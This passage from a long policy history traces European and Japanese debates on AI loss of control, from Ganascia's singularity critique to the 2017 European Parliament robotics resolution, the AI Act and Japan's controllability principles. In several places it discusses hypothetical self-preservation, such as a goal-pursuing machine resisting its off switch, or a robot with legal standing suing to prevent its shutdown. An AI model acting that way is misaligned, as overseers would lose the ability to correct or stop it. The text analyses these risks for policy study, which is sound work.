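The manifesto's forecasts are less careful. It predicted that within ten years the world's data would double every 12 hours, which would multiply the amount by about a billion billion in a month. It may also overrate nudging. In 2022 Maximilian Maier and colleagues re-analysed a large collection of nudging experiments and found no evidence of an average effect after correcting for journals' tendency to publish successes.

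Andrzej Zybertowicz, a sociologist in Toruń and an adviser to the Polish president, wanted to slow the technology itself. In 2015 he and his colleagues published *Samobójstwo Oświecenia?* ("The suicide of the Enlightenment?"). Enlightenment thinkers promised that science would make people freer and more rational, but Zybertowicz feared that it was destroying the person it was supposed to free. He argued that neuroscientists describe choices as brain processes that others can predict and influence, that companies use this knowledge, and that new technologies arrive faster than a society can understand them.

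The case for slowing down is that a society needs time to correct a harmful technology. It has to notice the harm, agree on its cause, pass a law and enforce it. If this takes ten years and the technology changes completely every three, the law will always deal with something people no longer use. Nazaretyan had a similar worry about power outgrowing restraint, but he hoped restraint would catch up, whereas Zybertowicz wanted to slow the growth of power.

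Truong's objection applies here, since a country that slows down alone may fall behind. The objection is especially awkward for Poland, which imports much of its digital technology and so has little of its own to slow. Zybertowicz's proposal makes most sense as an appeal to the countries where the large companies are based.

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation, also wanted a delay and called for a six-month pause in training powerful AI systems. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) quote its fear of "nonhuman minds" that might replace people. Zybertowicz's argument would justify a pause even if no such mind were possible.

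### Two French reports

Technology assessment is the European practice of advising parliaments on new technology through expert studies. In France, OPECST, a joint office of the two chambers, does this work. Its first big report on AI was de Ganay and Gillot (2017), *Pour une intelligence artificielle maîtrisée, utile et démystifiée* ("For an artificial intelligence that is under control, useful and demystified"). Claude de Ganay was a conservative deputy and Dominique Gillot a Socialist senator, and the office adopted their report unanimously on 14 March 2017.

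De Ganay and Gillot trace the French public debate to a 2015 letter from abroad about the potential dangers of AI. They treat superintelligence mainly as a fear to calm. The first of their fifteen proposals is to avoid overly strict legal constraints on research, and the last is to be vigilant about "spectacular and alarmist" uses of the idea of AI and images of robots. In between, they ask for safe, transparent and fair algorithms, a charter, ethics courses for engineers, and a national institute to lead public debate.

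These were reasonable priorities in 2017, when biased software was already in use and superintelligence was still hypothetical. But a parliament that treats a forecast as a problem of public education has no reason to check whether the forecast is coming true. De Ganay and Gillot could have named AI abilities that would make them reconsider, such as doing AI research without human help.

The French data protection authority, CNIL, paid more attention to delegation. A 2016 law required it to organise a debate on the ethics of digital technology, and it chose algorithms as the subject. At the launch in January 2017, its president, Isabelle Falque-Pierrotin, said that algorithms held promise but frightened the French, according to CNIL's *Événement de lancement du cycle de débats publics sur les enjeux éthiques*. The report, *Comment permettre à l'homme de garder la main ?* ("How can humans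 keep the upper hand?"), came out that December.

CNIL's *Algorithms and artificial intelligence* bases its approach on two principles, loyalty and "continued attention and vigilance". Loyalty means that an algorithm should not work against the interests of its users, including their interests as citizens. Vigilance means that everyone involved, from designer to user, should keep asking whether the system still does what it should. The report gives good reasons for vigilance: systems that learn can change after someone has approved them, each company in a long chain sees only its own part, and people tend to trust machines too much.

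Automation also makes people less vigilant. If the bank's program makes one serious error in a thousand cases and an officer handles twenty cases a day, the officer will see an error about once every fifty working days. Few people stay alert for that long. The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in 1983, explaining that operators get less practice at handling failures as machines become more reliable. A legal duty to be vigilant would therefore achieve little without practical measures, such as planting false recommendations to see whether officers catch them, or making officers decide some cases before they see the score.

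In Le Quotidien du Médecin's *A terme, l'intelligence artificielle se substituera-t-elle au médecin ?*, the computer scientist Jean-Gabriel Ganascia described the same difficulty in medicine: doctors could lose their skills if machines made the decisions and doctors only carried them out. He was fairly optimistic that this would not happen, because he expected AI to help doctors search the medical literature rather than replace them.

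### Ganascia's case against the singularity

Ganascia was a professor in Paris and chaired the ethics committee of France's national research organisation, the CNRS. Ganascia (2017), in *Le mythe de la Singularité*, asked whether people should fear AI and answered that they should fear something else. His case rests on three premises:

1. Exponential trends do not last, so they cannot carry machines to a singularity.
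2. Computing speed is not intelligence.
3. The companies that warn about the singularity also profit from AI.

He concluded that the singularity is a myth, and that it distracts people from the political power of those companies.

The first premise is aimed at Kurzweil, who relied on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Transistors cannot shrink for ever. The neurobiologist Yehezkel Ben-Ari added a biological objection in a review of the book, *The pseudo-scientific vision of the evolution reviewed by the preachers* (2017). Mass extinctions interrupted evolution about 445, 370, 250, 200 and 66 million years ago, and these dates do not fit an exponential curve. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks evolution has progressed smoothly, but it is irrelevant to progress in chips.

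Even a trend that must end can go on long enough to matter. Many trends follow an S-shaped curve, in which growth proceeds at its full rate multiplied by (1 − A/K), where A is the present level and K is the ceiling. If the ceiling is ten times the present level, growth has slowed by 10 per cent, and if it is a thousand times the present level, by 0.1 per cent. These two cases are hard to tell apart in rough historical data. We can therefore know that a trend will level off without knowing whether it will do so before or after machines surpass people.

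In *Les promesses de la singularité technologique* (2025), which builds on Ganascia's book, Leroux and Larivée recall that the head of the chipmaker Nvidia declared Moore's law dead and the head of Intel declared it alive a few days later, each while presenting new products. AI did not have to wait for smaller transistors, because developers bought more chips and ran them in parallel. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the computing power used to train leading AI models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, compared with about 1.4-fold under Moore's law.

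This growth cannot last for ever either, as Ganascia would have expected. Another decade at fourfold a year would multiply the computing power about a million times, and factories, electricity or money would probably run short first. His premise about the trend is right, but the machines have kept improving.

The second premise is true as a statement about concepts. A pocket calculator is faster at arithmetic than any person and understands nothing. But the better arguments for an intelligence explosion do not rely on equating speed with intelligence. According to an article in the South China Morning Post, Chalmers offered one whose premise is that the two are logically independent. His version depends on whether the method that produces a human-level machine can be extended to produce a better one. Speed alone could also make a machine hard to control. One that thought no better than a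 person but a thousand times faster would do almost three years of planning in a day.

Speed also contributed to the abilities that Ganascia thought it could not explain. The French technology blog Opinions Libres (2016) described neural networks as an old idea that was advancing slowly in principle but worked much better in practice on faster hardware. It also pointed out that nobody was measuring progress in algorithms. Critics who looked only at chips therefore missed part of the improvement.

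Well before late 2026, results in mathematics and biology had made the premise a poor guide to what machines would be able to do. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each earned a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. Each solved five of the six problems within the pupils' time limit of two sessions of four and a half hours. In 2024, two of the scientists behind AlphaFold, a DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

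Systems that do well on hard problems have also made mistakes that no competent person would. In *IA, quo vadis ?* (2025), the philosopher Daniel Andler and the cognitive scientist Mehdi Khamassi give the example of a simple question: if five shirts take five hours to dry in the sun, how long do 30 shirts take? ChatGPT answered 30 hours, as if the shirts had to dry one after another. Newer models that work through a problem in steps avoid many but not all of these mistakes. Ganascia's distinction still describes something real about these systems, even though they can now do work that he would surely have called intelligent in a person.

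Ganascia used the French expression *pompier pyromane*, a firefighter who starts fires, for his third premise. Leroux and Larivée apply the expression to people such as Musk, who warn about AI and invest large sums in it. They suspect the warnings keep these people looking respectable if something goes wrong. A warning that a product might end the world can also advertise it, because such a product must be powerful.

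But someone who profits from a claim may still be right. The charge of self-interest also doesn't fit most of the people who first made the argument, since Good, Hawking and Bostrom had no AI company to promote. Nor does it fit Yoshua Bengio well. His 2022 blog post *Superintelligence: Futurology vs. Science* dismissed precise forecasts of superhuman AI as the stuff of science fiction films. He later became one of the best-known scientists to warn of the danger, and he had no product to sell. A company's financial interest is more useful for judging the remedies it proposes. When a large company asks for regulation, it is worth finding out whether smaller rivals could afford to comply.

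Ganascia's conclusion about power holds up better than his premises about machines. In La Réserve Magazine's *Is our human authenticity under threat from artificial intelligence?*, he contrasts democratic states, which have territories and strict rules, with digital companies that do not have to account for what they do. He still held this view when he told Visionary Marketing (2024) that people must keep control of the machine and be wary of those behind it. But this is no reason to dismiss the danger of losing control of the machines themselves, because a company that answers to nobody is also less likely to stop when its engineers report that they cannot control a system.

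### French and German assessments since 2024

German technology assessors have long distrusted arguments based on distant futures. In 2007 the philosopher Alfred Nordmann criticised what he called speculative ethics, which begins with "if this technology were possible, we would face these problems" and soon treats the problems as if they were already here. Dupuy deliberately recommended something very similar. Nordmann thought speculation took scarce attention away from present problems, while Dupuy thought belief was scarce and much harder to get for future problems than for present ones.

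Researchers at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, which runs the German parliament's technology assessment office, developed a method called vision assessment. They study a prediction as an event in the present by asking who makes it, what assumptions it rests on and what it leads people to do. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, all affiliated with the institute, applied the method to AI and existential risk. They found 233 entries in two databases of academic journals and, after removing duplicates and unsuitable papers, read 81.

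Almost none of the 81 discussed the chips, electricity, investment or politics that any advanced AI would depend on. Many gave exact probabilities on thin evidence, and many assumed that machines would become conscious. Bareis and colleagues conclude that these scenarios are closer to "wishful worries" than to a priority for policymakers. They want more attention to who owns AI infrastructure and to the harm it already does.

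Their complaint about missing conditions is fair, but those conditions could either reduce the danger or increase it. A shortage of chips would slow AI development, while a race between states for those chips could lead them to skip precautions. They searched for English-language articles with phrases such as "existential risk" and "rogue AI", which would miss many technical studies of how existing systems behave. Poor arguments in 81 papers are weak evidence that the danger is small. An AI system, like the bank's program, does not have to be conscious to escape control.

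In France, official language about AI has changed less than the technology. The parliamentary office, OPECST, returned to the subject in *Les nouveaux développements de l'intelligence artificielle* (Sabatou, Chaize and Narassiguin, 2024). In its summary of the report, OPECST still refers to irrational fears and inflated hopes, but it also calls AI an increasingly political matter that needs democratic control. At another hearing in April 2026, the office's president, Stéphane Piednoir, said that the extraordinary advances sometimes made one dizzy (OPECST, *Où va l'IA ?*, 2026).

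Ganascia's suspicion of the industry remains common among French academics. An essay in La Vie des idées (2025) argues that using words such as "learning" and "intelligence" for machines spreads a transhumanist ideology that serves Californian companies. The sociologist Dominique Boullier fears that language models will become the accepted procedure for establishing what is true. He thinks this could lead to a general failure in how the world governs its knowledge, according to a review of his book in the same magazine (La Vie des idées, 2026). This is the bank's problem on a much larger scale, since people who check every claim with a model have no other way to check the model itself.

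Andler and Khamassi take loss of control more seriously than most of their French predecessors. They argue that AI could become "superpowerful" without resembling human intelligence. Such a system would give correct answers that nobody could have found or can explain, and it would escape people's control because they would not understand how it worked. With AI agents at every level of everyday software, people might lose track of where their information and decisions came from. Andler and Khamassi think we should prepare for this, but they consider fears that such systems would subjugate or exterminate humanity exaggerated.

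Their reassurance depends on Ganascia's distinction between acting without human intervention and choosing one's own goals, which he had repeated in the *UNESCO Courier* in 2018. Andler and Khamassi add that a robot may choose the steps towards a goal people have set. Their example is a robot given the task of becoming unbeatable at chess, which decides by itself that it must first recharge its battery. It recharges because it cannot play without power, which is also why Omohundro's chess robot resists being switched off.

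## Human control as a legal duty: the European Parliament

Several of the French and German critics wanted the law to keep people in charge of machines. The European Parliament took up that idea on 16 February 2017, adopting a resolution on robots and AI that called human control over intelligent machines essential. An earlier draft had also warned that AI might threaten humanity's survival. Members removed the warning before the final vote, and their amendments show fairly clearly who wanted this.

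### The first codes for robots

Roboticists had started writing on the ethics of their work about ten years earlier. Gianmarco Veruggio, an Italian engineer who coined the word "roboethics", led the group that produced the *EURON Roboethics Roadmap* in 2006 for a research network funded by the European Commission. By roboethics he meant the ethics of the people who design, make and use robots, so the roadmap has no rules for the machines. His group looked about ten years ahead and set aside robot consciousness and free will as premature.

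The roadmap raises concerns about robots that learn, because their makers cannot fully predict what they will do. It calls for operators to be able to limit a robot's autonomy whenever nobody can guarantee that it will behave correctly. It also proposes identification numbers, like those on cars, and recorders like the black boxes in aircraft. The Parliament's resolution contains similar ideas. The roadmap plausibly influenced it, but the resolution does not cite the roadmap and the link is undocumented.

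In March 2007 South Korea's industry ministry announced that it would draw up a Robot Ethics Charter, and appointed a small panel that included a science-fiction writer. Officials wanted to stop robots from harming people and people from abusing robots. They planned to draw on Isaac Asimov's laws, under which a robot must not harm people, must obey them and must protect itself, in that order of priority. A 2008 law on promoting intelligent robots allowed the government to issue such a charter, but the charter never became a binding code.

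The Parliament later declared that Asimov's laws, which he had addressed to the robots, apply to designers, producers and operators, since nobody can turn the laws into machine code. It thus combined Asimov's laws with the approach of Veruggio, who had addressed his advice to people.

### One sentence about losing control

Mady Delvaux, a socialist from Luxembourg, led the Parliament's work on robots. The Parliament's Committee on Legal Affairs set up a working group in January 2015, and Delvaux presented a draft resolution, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2016), on 31 May 2016. The recitals in such a text give reasons, and the numbered paragraphs that follow make requests. Most of Delvaux's recitals concern jobs, robot sales and gaps in the law on damages.

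In Recital I, Delvaux wrote that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity "within the space of a few decades". If people did not prepare, this could challenge "humanity's capacity to control its own creation", and perhaps also its ability to decide its own future and "ensure the survival of the species".

This is a short version of the English-speaking safety community's argument, including the demand to prepare in advance. The recital cites no source. The working group began seven weeks after Hawking's warning on the BBC, so the concern probably came from the English-speaking debate, but the timing alone doesn't prove it. An International Business Times reporter linked the committee's later vote to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and suggested that European lawmakers were listening, but this was the reporter's own association. The resolution mentions Asimov, Mary Shelley and the Czech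 writer Karel Čapek, but not Bostrom.

By 26 October 2016 the committee's members had tabled more than 300 amendments. The first 132 are in the European Parliament's *Amendment 1* (2016), and five of them concern recital I:

| Proposed by | Change to recital I |
| --- | --- |
| Marietje Schaake and Matthijs van Miltenburg (Netherlands), Kaja Kallas (Estonia) | Delete it |
| Axel Voss (Germany) | Keep the claim that AI could surpass people within decades, and delete the danger |
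| Angel Dzhambazki (Bulgaria) | Keep the danger, but place it "at some future point" and ask for close monitoring |
| Notis Marias (Greece) | Keep the danger, but say that AI could surpass people "to some degree" |
| Mady Delvaux (Luxembourg) | Keep the danger, but replace the few decades with "a long-term perspective" |

The sentence became recital P of the European Parliament's resolution, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), which keeps only the possibility that "in the long-term, AI could surpass human intellectual capacity".

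None of the five amendments has exactly this wording, but Voss's cut and Delvaux's change of date together produce it, so the committee most likely combined the two. The European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), dated 27 January 2017, already has the short version, so the committee had made the cut by then. Voss, a Christian Democrat, is therefore the most likely source of the cut, while the three liberals would have gone further. Delvaux was willing to give up the date but had wanted to keep the reference to the danger.

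Voss attached no reasons to his amendment. Some of the opponents' thinking appears in the record of the plenary debate, the European Parliament's *A robotikára vonatkozó polgári jogi szabályok (vita)* (2017). Kallas said that anyone who thinks of robots in terms of *Star Wars* and *Terminator* misunderstands them, and that politicians should look at the facts. Dita Charanzová, a Czech liberal, wanted to keep to "the current realities of robotic systems".

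Members also removed the draft's most speculative hope, "virtually unbounded prosperity" in the longer term. Delvaux, who had written the phrase, and Marias both proposed deleting it. But the committee kept the opening recital on Frankenstein's monster, the Golem of Prague and Čapek's robots, which Schaake, Kallas and van Miltenburg had tried to delete. The resolution therefore begins with stories about creations that escape control, but omits the draft's warning that this could happen with AI.

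Shortening the recital also removed its explanation of why it matters whether AI surpasses people. The draft gave a consequence of that possibility and a reason to prepare, but the final version states only the possibility.

Marias also proposed a new recital, amendment 45, which he filed in Greek. It cites Hawking as one of several internationally recognised scholars who had objected to "technical intelligence". Politicians rarely named the source of their alarm in this way, but Marias had a different concern from Hawking. Hawking feared machines that could redesign themselves faster than people could keep up, while Marias was mainly worried that companies were developing robots without conditions and that this would alienate people from human nature. The resolution did not include the amendment.

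### What the members added

Other amendments strengthened the text. Delvaux's draft contained no general demand for human control, but in paragraph 3 of its resolution the European Parliament considered it essential "to guarantee that humans have control over intelligent machines at all times". Parltrack's *20 Amendments of Marco ZULLO related to 2015/2103(INL)* (2016), a page on a website that follows the Parliament's work, lists an amendment with the same words under the name of Marco Zullo, an Italian from the Five Star Movement. The call for black boxes in paragraph 12 also comes from an amendment listed under his name. Another would have made humans always responsible for what robots do, but the committee limited this to "at least at the present stage".

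Paragraph 3 also says that robots should complement human abilities and not replace them. That sentence came from the industry committee, where Kallas was in charge of the opinion. She thus helped to write the paragraph demanding control, although she had wanted to delete the warning about losing it.

The new recital right after the shortened one came from Max Andersson, a Swedish Green. It says that automated decision-making affects the choices of businesses, courts and public authorities, and that it needs built-in "human control and verification". Andersson was describing the problem of the bank whose officers stop overruling its program. Concern that people might stop checking machines thus replaced the fear of machines outgrowing humanity in this part of the text.

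Delvaux's draft had asked for research programmes with "short-term verification" of their results. Although members deleted their only description of a long-term danger, in paragraph 7 of the resolution they asked for research into "possible long-term risks and opportunities". They also asked for a public debate and for safety evaluations that follow the precautionary principle, which lets authorities act against a serious danger before it has been proved.

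Demanding human control was easier than explaining why people might lose it, because the demand required no forecast. Members who feared extinction could support it alongside members who feared biased software or unemployment. The civil liberties committee wanted robots to obey people and remain under their control, even robots that might one day modify themselves. According to the European Parliament's report, 47 members voted for the committee's opinion, none voted against and two abstained.

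Such broad agreement was possible partly because nobody had to define "control at all times". The phrase cannot mean that a person approves every action, because some devices have to act too quickly. A car's airbag must fire within a few hundredths of a second, and a driver needs at least two tenths to react. People control an airbag by deciding beforehand when it may fire, which works for a device with one simple job. It is much harder to set such rules for a system that chooses its own steps towards a goal, because its designers cannot list all the steps in advance.

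### Registers, switches and damages

In the resolution, the European Parliament also asked for an EU register for advanced robots where "relevant and necessary", and asked the Commission to consider an agency for robotics and AI. Delvaux's draft had asked for both without these qualifications.

An annex contains a charter that the Parliament's own technology assessment office helped write. Its "licence for designers" calls for "obvious opt-out mechanisms (kill switches)" consistent with reasonable design objectives. This sentence is unchanged from the draft. The charter's code of conduct for engineers is voluntary.

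That code also makes reversibility a necessary condition of controllability, which Japanese officials were making a policy principle at about the same time. Under the code, a robot should have a model of which actions it can undo and how, so that its user can return to an earlier, safe stage of the work. Reversibility is useful when a robot puts a box on the wrong shelf, but it is too strict as a general condition, because a surgeon cannot undo a cut but may still have full control of the knife. A better rule would require more caution, such as a person's approval, before an irreversible action.

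The charter treats a kill switch as a part that a designer installs. Omohundro and Yudkowsky's institute worried that a machine pursuing a goal might have a reason to stop people from using the switch. The designers' licence does not address this possibility. The omission hardly mattered for the robots of 2017, which could not have understood what a switch was for, but a rule meant to cover AI that surpasses people would need to correct it.

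Most of the resolution concerns liability, or who pays when a robot causes damage. Delvaux had wanted strict liability, under which victims only have to prove that the robot caused the damage. The final text leaves the Commission to choose between this and a "risk management approach", which holds liable whoever was best able to reduce the risk.

In the draft, the more a robot could learn or act by itself, the less responsibility other people had for what it did, so a manufacturer could have reduced its liability by giving people less control. The resolution improved the incentives by dropping that rule and making the trainer of a more autonomous robot more responsible.

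Liability can give makers a financial reason to build safer machines. Suppose each robot has a 1 per cent chance of causing €1 million of damage, and its maker has to pay for all of it. The expected cost is €10,000 a robot, so an improved off switch that halves the risk saves the maker €5,000 and is worth fitting if it costs €3,000. If the law caps the maker's payment at €100,000, the same switch saves only €500, and a maker who thinks only of costs will leave it out. The Parliament asked the Commission to consider a cap on liability for companies that pay into a compensation fund.

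Bankruptcy also limits liability, since a company cannot pay more than it owns, and nobody can sue if there are no survivors. Liability law is therefore a good remedy for ordinary accidents, but it gives companies little reason to prevent the disaster in Delvaux's original sentence.

### Electronic persons

The most disputed proposal was to make robots "electronic persons". In her draft, Delvaux asked the Commission to study a legal status for the most sophisticated robots, with rights and obligations, including a duty to pay for damage they cause. Another clause would have let a compensation fund take in investments, donations and payments for a robot's services. Members removed the mention of rights and these sources of money, and postponed the status itself to "the long run".

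The legal affairs committee had commissioned a study of the draft from Nathalie Nevejans, a French legal scholar at the University of Artois. In *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics*, Nevejans (2016) called electronic personality unhelpful and inappropriate. Her main argument begins with companies, which can be legal persons only because humans act for them. If a human also acts for the robot, the new status is a complicated way of reaching someone the law could hold liable directly. If nobody does, a machine without consciousness or a will of its own would have to take part in legal life by itself, which she thought impossible in the 10 to 15 years that the draft covered.

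The first half of the dilemma overlooks that legal personality separates a company's debts from those of its owners, which would probably have been its main use for robots too. But this strengthens Nevejans's conclusion, because a manufacturer could make an electronic person with little money liable for a dangerous robot, and victims would have nobody else to claim from. She preferred compulsory insurance, perhaps with a compensation fund, which would pay victims without creating a new kind of legal person.

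She also asked whether a farm robot could demand leave or a care robot a salary. This argument is weaker, because lawmakers can grant some rights without others. Companies, for example, can own property but cannot vote or marry.

The draft's financial clause was more relevant to loss of control than anyone in the public debate seems to have noticed. A robot with an income and legal standing could pay people to work for it, rent computers and perhaps go to court to prevent its own shutdown. It would also be a customer, which would have weakened one of the main reasons to doubt Truong's theory of succession, that machines need human customers.

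Nevejans rejected electronic persons but took the danger in recital I seriously. She wrote that Gates, Hawking and Musk had revived the fear of robots "not without justification". She wanted authorities to identify and strictly regulate dangerous areas of research, such as robots that copy themselves. She also wanted strict rules for research that might produce conscious machines, because such machines might displace humanity through natural selection. Metzinger wanted to stop the same research for the machines' sake. The resolution has no comparable limits on research.

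Nevejans traced the Western fear of robots to old stories such as the Golem and thought people in the Far East did not share it, citing Shinto and the Japanese comic hero Astro Boy. South Korea's plan for a charter does not fit this contrast well, since its officials wanted to protect people from robots too.

### Human-in-command

On 31 May 2017 the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU body that represents employers, trade unions and other groups, adopted an opinion on AI by Catelijne Muller, a Dutch member from the trade-union side. The opinion called for a "human-in-command" approach, in which machines remain machines and people keep control of them at all times.

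Muller also opposed legal status for robots because it could create moral hazard, where people take less care because somebody else bears the consequences of their mistakes. The opinion covered eleven areas, including superintelligence. It cited Hawking's view that general AI could mean the end of humanity, and mentioned experts who wanted a kill switch. An official EU text therefore mentioned the danger again less than four months after the Parliament's vote, this time with a source. By the sources test, the section on superintelligence is imported from the English-language literature on AI risk, while the arguments about work, inequality and liability do not depend on that literature.

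Human-in-command differs from two better-known forms of supervision. At the bank, a loan officer who has to approve every decision is *in the loop*. A manager who watches the program and steps in when something looks wrong is *on the loop*. The directors are *in command* if they can decide whether to use the program at all, for which loans, and when to stop. The other two forms apply only once someone has decided to use the program.

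But the directors' authority to stop is of little use once the bank's officers have lost their skills. To stay in control, the bank would have to keep some trained officers and have them handle a share of the loans, even if this cost more. The opinion barely addresses who should pay for this spare capacity.

### From the resolution to the AI Act

The Parliament adopted its resolution by 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions. The Parliament could only ask for a law, because the Commission has the right to propose EU legislation. In the debate, the Commission's representative, Carlos Moedas, replied that several existing laws covered robots and that the new proposals needed wider consultation. The Commission later sent a written response, as Parltrack records, but never proposed the separate directive on robots. In 2021 it proposed the AI Act, which became law in 2024.

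Several parts of the Act resemble the 2017 resolution, but resemblance is weak evidence of influence:

| The Parliament in 2017 | The AI Act | Evidence for a link |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human control at all times | Human oversight of high-risk systems | Documented, but indirect |
| Kill switches | A "stop" button or similar procedure | Plausible; factory machines already had emergency stops |
| A register of advanced robots | A database of high-risk systems | Plausible |
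| Black boxes | Automatic records of what a system did | Plausible |
| Electronic persons | No such status | None |
| Research into long-term risks | Duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Weak; the wording has other documented sources |

The best-documented way that human oversight reached the Act is through the Commission's expert group on AI, on which both Muller and Metzinger sat. The group's 2019 ethics guidelines list human agency and oversight first among seven requirements and describe human-in-command as one form of oversight. The Act refers to those guidelines. Muller's membership and the shared term "human-in-command" make her influence likely, but they do not show how much of the final law is due to her. The Parliament's 2020 resolution on the ethics of AI also refers to its 2017 resolution, and the Commission mentioned the 2020 resolutions when it proposed the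 Act. These citations show that officials knew of the earlier texts, but not that the texts changed what they wrote.

Article 14 of the Act is far more precise than "control at all times". It applies to high-risk systems, which include programs that score borrowers. The people who supervise such a system must be able to understand its limits, overrule it and stop it safely. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. This addresses the bank's problem directly, although a law can more easily allow an officer to overrule a program than give the officer a reason to do so.

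The Council and the Parliament added the rules on general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, during negotiations on the Commission's 2021 proposal. They gave these rules much more attention after the release of ChatGPT. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Its developer must test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

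A recital on those risks mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The same words appear in the declaration that 28 countries and the EU signed at an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. The recital's mention of models that copy themselves or train other models follows a code of conduct that the G7 countries had published two days before the declaration. The idea of losing control thus returned to EU law in terms used by the English-speaking safety community.

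A code of practice from July 2025, which companies can use to show that they comply, goes further by listing loss of control as one of four risks that developers must always assess. It defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake were among the experts who chaired the drafting. In 2016, Schaake had proposed deleting Delvaux's sentence. Her two positions are compatible, since a politician could reasonably find a warning about human survival out of place in a text on robot liability and still want developers to test for the danger once it looked closer.

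In late 2026 the rules for general-purpose models are further along than those on human oversight. Developers of these models have had duties since August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission can fine them up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 14, on human oversight, was due to apply to most high-risk systems on the same day. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing it for most of them until as late as December 2027, because the technical standards were not ready.

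The EU addressed liability, the main subject of the 2017 resolution, in separate legislation. The Commission proposed a directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. A revised directive on defective products treats software as a product, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law.

In the resolution, members of the Parliament wanted people to keep control during "the development of robotics and AI", but the Act generally does not cover research, testing and development before a company puts a system or model on the market or into service. Developers of the most powerful models commit to assessing risks earlier if they sign the code of practice, but signing is voluntary. A model could therefore escape control inside a laboratory and cause harm before the law's main duties applied.

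## Controllability as a design principle: Japan

The European Parliament demanded human control "at all times" but did not define it. By then, experts at Japan's communications ministry had spent about two years working out what such a demand could mean for engineers. They called the goal controllability (*seigyo kanōsei*), meaning people's ability to limit, redirect or stop an AI system, and divided it into tests and design choices. The ministry is responsible for telecommunications, and its experts worried less about a single highly intelligent machine than about many connected machines.

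### Four stages of AI networking

A study group at the ministry first reported on the subject in 2015. It mostly rejected Kurzweil's prediction that the singularity would come in 2045. Members expected machines to surpass people in some respects by then, but not to match them in abilities that depend on having a body and living in a society. They thought engineers could eventually build AI superior to humans. They recommended principles for AI research and described the stages by which the technology would spread.

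In February 2016 the ministry gave the subject to a larger conference of engineers, lawyers, economists and philosophers, chaired by Osamu Sudoh of the University of Tokyo. Its interim report, *AIネットワーク化が拓く智連社会* (April 2016) ("The Wisdom Network Society opened up by AI networking"), applied the four stages to networks:

1. Each AI works alone, perhaps over the internet, and helps people with particular tasks.
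2. AIs connect with one another and coordinate parts of society automatically.
3. AI networks connect with human bodies and brains and extend what people can do.
4. People and AI networks live together, and almost everyone depends on the networks every day.

In the fourth stage, the networks would surround people like air and might serve them as a capable butler or a friend. The stages need not come strictly in order. A later document, *報告書2017（案）* ("Report 2017, draft"), notes that links with the brain and body could come before AI systems cooperate with one another.

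In April 2016 the conference placed loss of control in the fourth stage because it associated the risk with highly autonomous networks. It called this an uncertain risk, one whose probability and severity nobody could estimate, and contrasted it with accidents involving drones or self-driving cars.

The conference took its approach to such risks from public administration and administrative law, not from Bostrom or Yudkowsky. Japanese food safety officials assess a risk, manage it and discuss it with the public, and the conference adopted the same three steps. It also drew on German administrative law, which distinguishes probable dangers from risks that nobody can assess with confidence.

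The Japanese experts were more hesitant than Jonas to prioritize pessimistic forecasts. They discussed the precautionary principle but cited the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who objects that preventing one risk can create another. They proposed writing several scenarios and preparing a response to each, so that officials could start work before anyone had settled which forecast was right.

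### Loss of control in twenty scenarios

The conference tried this out on robots in its final report, *AIネットワーク化の影響とリスク* ("Impacts and risks of AI networking", June 2016). It chose them because accidents are easier to imagine with physical machines. For each scenario, it estimated when the risk would appear, how likely it was, how much harm it would do and which secondary risks it might set off. It then suggested how to manage the risk and whom to inform.

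The slides for the June report set out twenty scenarios. They list loss of control as the main risk in two and as a secondary risk in six others. The table shows those two and the most speculative of the six.

| Scenario | Onset | Probability | Harm | What could follow | Proposed response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An attacker hijacks a robot's firmware, the software built into it | Stage 1 | Low | Large | Other robots stop or go out of control | Disconnect the robot, stop it, then restore it |
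| A self-driving car fails and its driver can no longer take over | Stage 1, in the 2020s | Medium | Medium | Accidents; people lose their transport | Tests and courses to keep up drivers' skills |
| Abandoned "stray robots" band together and demand the vote | Stage 4 | Low | Large | Loss of control | Register robots; restrict in advance the development of AI that might rebel |

The conference concluded from the first two cases that small, local losses of control could happen much earlier than it had thought in April, and that developers and users needed to prepare for them soon. This conclusion was correct. In July 2015 two American security researchers had already rewritten firmware in a Jeep over the internet and cut its power on a motorway. In March 2021 Honda began leasing a hundred cars in Japan that drove themselves in slow traffic but relied on the driver to take over.

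But the conference reached its conclusion partly by changing what it counted as loss of control. In April the term had meant an autonomous system that nobody could restrain. In the firmware case, somebody still controls the robot, though it is the wrong person, and better passwords or encryption would help. The driver's case is closer to that of the bank whose officers forgot how to judge a borrower. Neither case shows whether the original danger will come earlier or later than stage four. The broader definition did give officials a problem they could work on in 2016, unlike a danger several decades away.

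The conference's other conclusion was that failures could spread from one machine to others through the network. If each failed robot causes an average of 0.5 more to fail, one initial failure leads to 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, or two failures in total on average. If each causes 0.9 more, the total is ten. At 1 or above, the series has no limit, and a single failure could spread through the whole network. Disconnecting a failed robot quickly lowers the number of further failures it causes, which protects the other robots even if nobody can repair the first one.

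The proposed response to the stray robots is the strictest in this part of the report. To restrict potentially rebellious AI before anyone develops it, a government would need some power over research, which the conference's main proposals did not give it.

### From Bostrom's book to a list of tasks

The ministry's experts proposed eight principles for AI development: transparency, user support, controllability, security, safety, privacy, ethics and accountability. They modelled the principles on the privacy and security guidelines of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that often writes non-binding standards. The ministry hoped the OECD would eventually adopt these principles too.

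The principle of controllability has three parts, which the June report presents as subjects for further study:

- *Assessing the risks.* Developers should consider what happens when many different AIs share a network, when users or outsiders modify an AI, and when an AI modifies itself.
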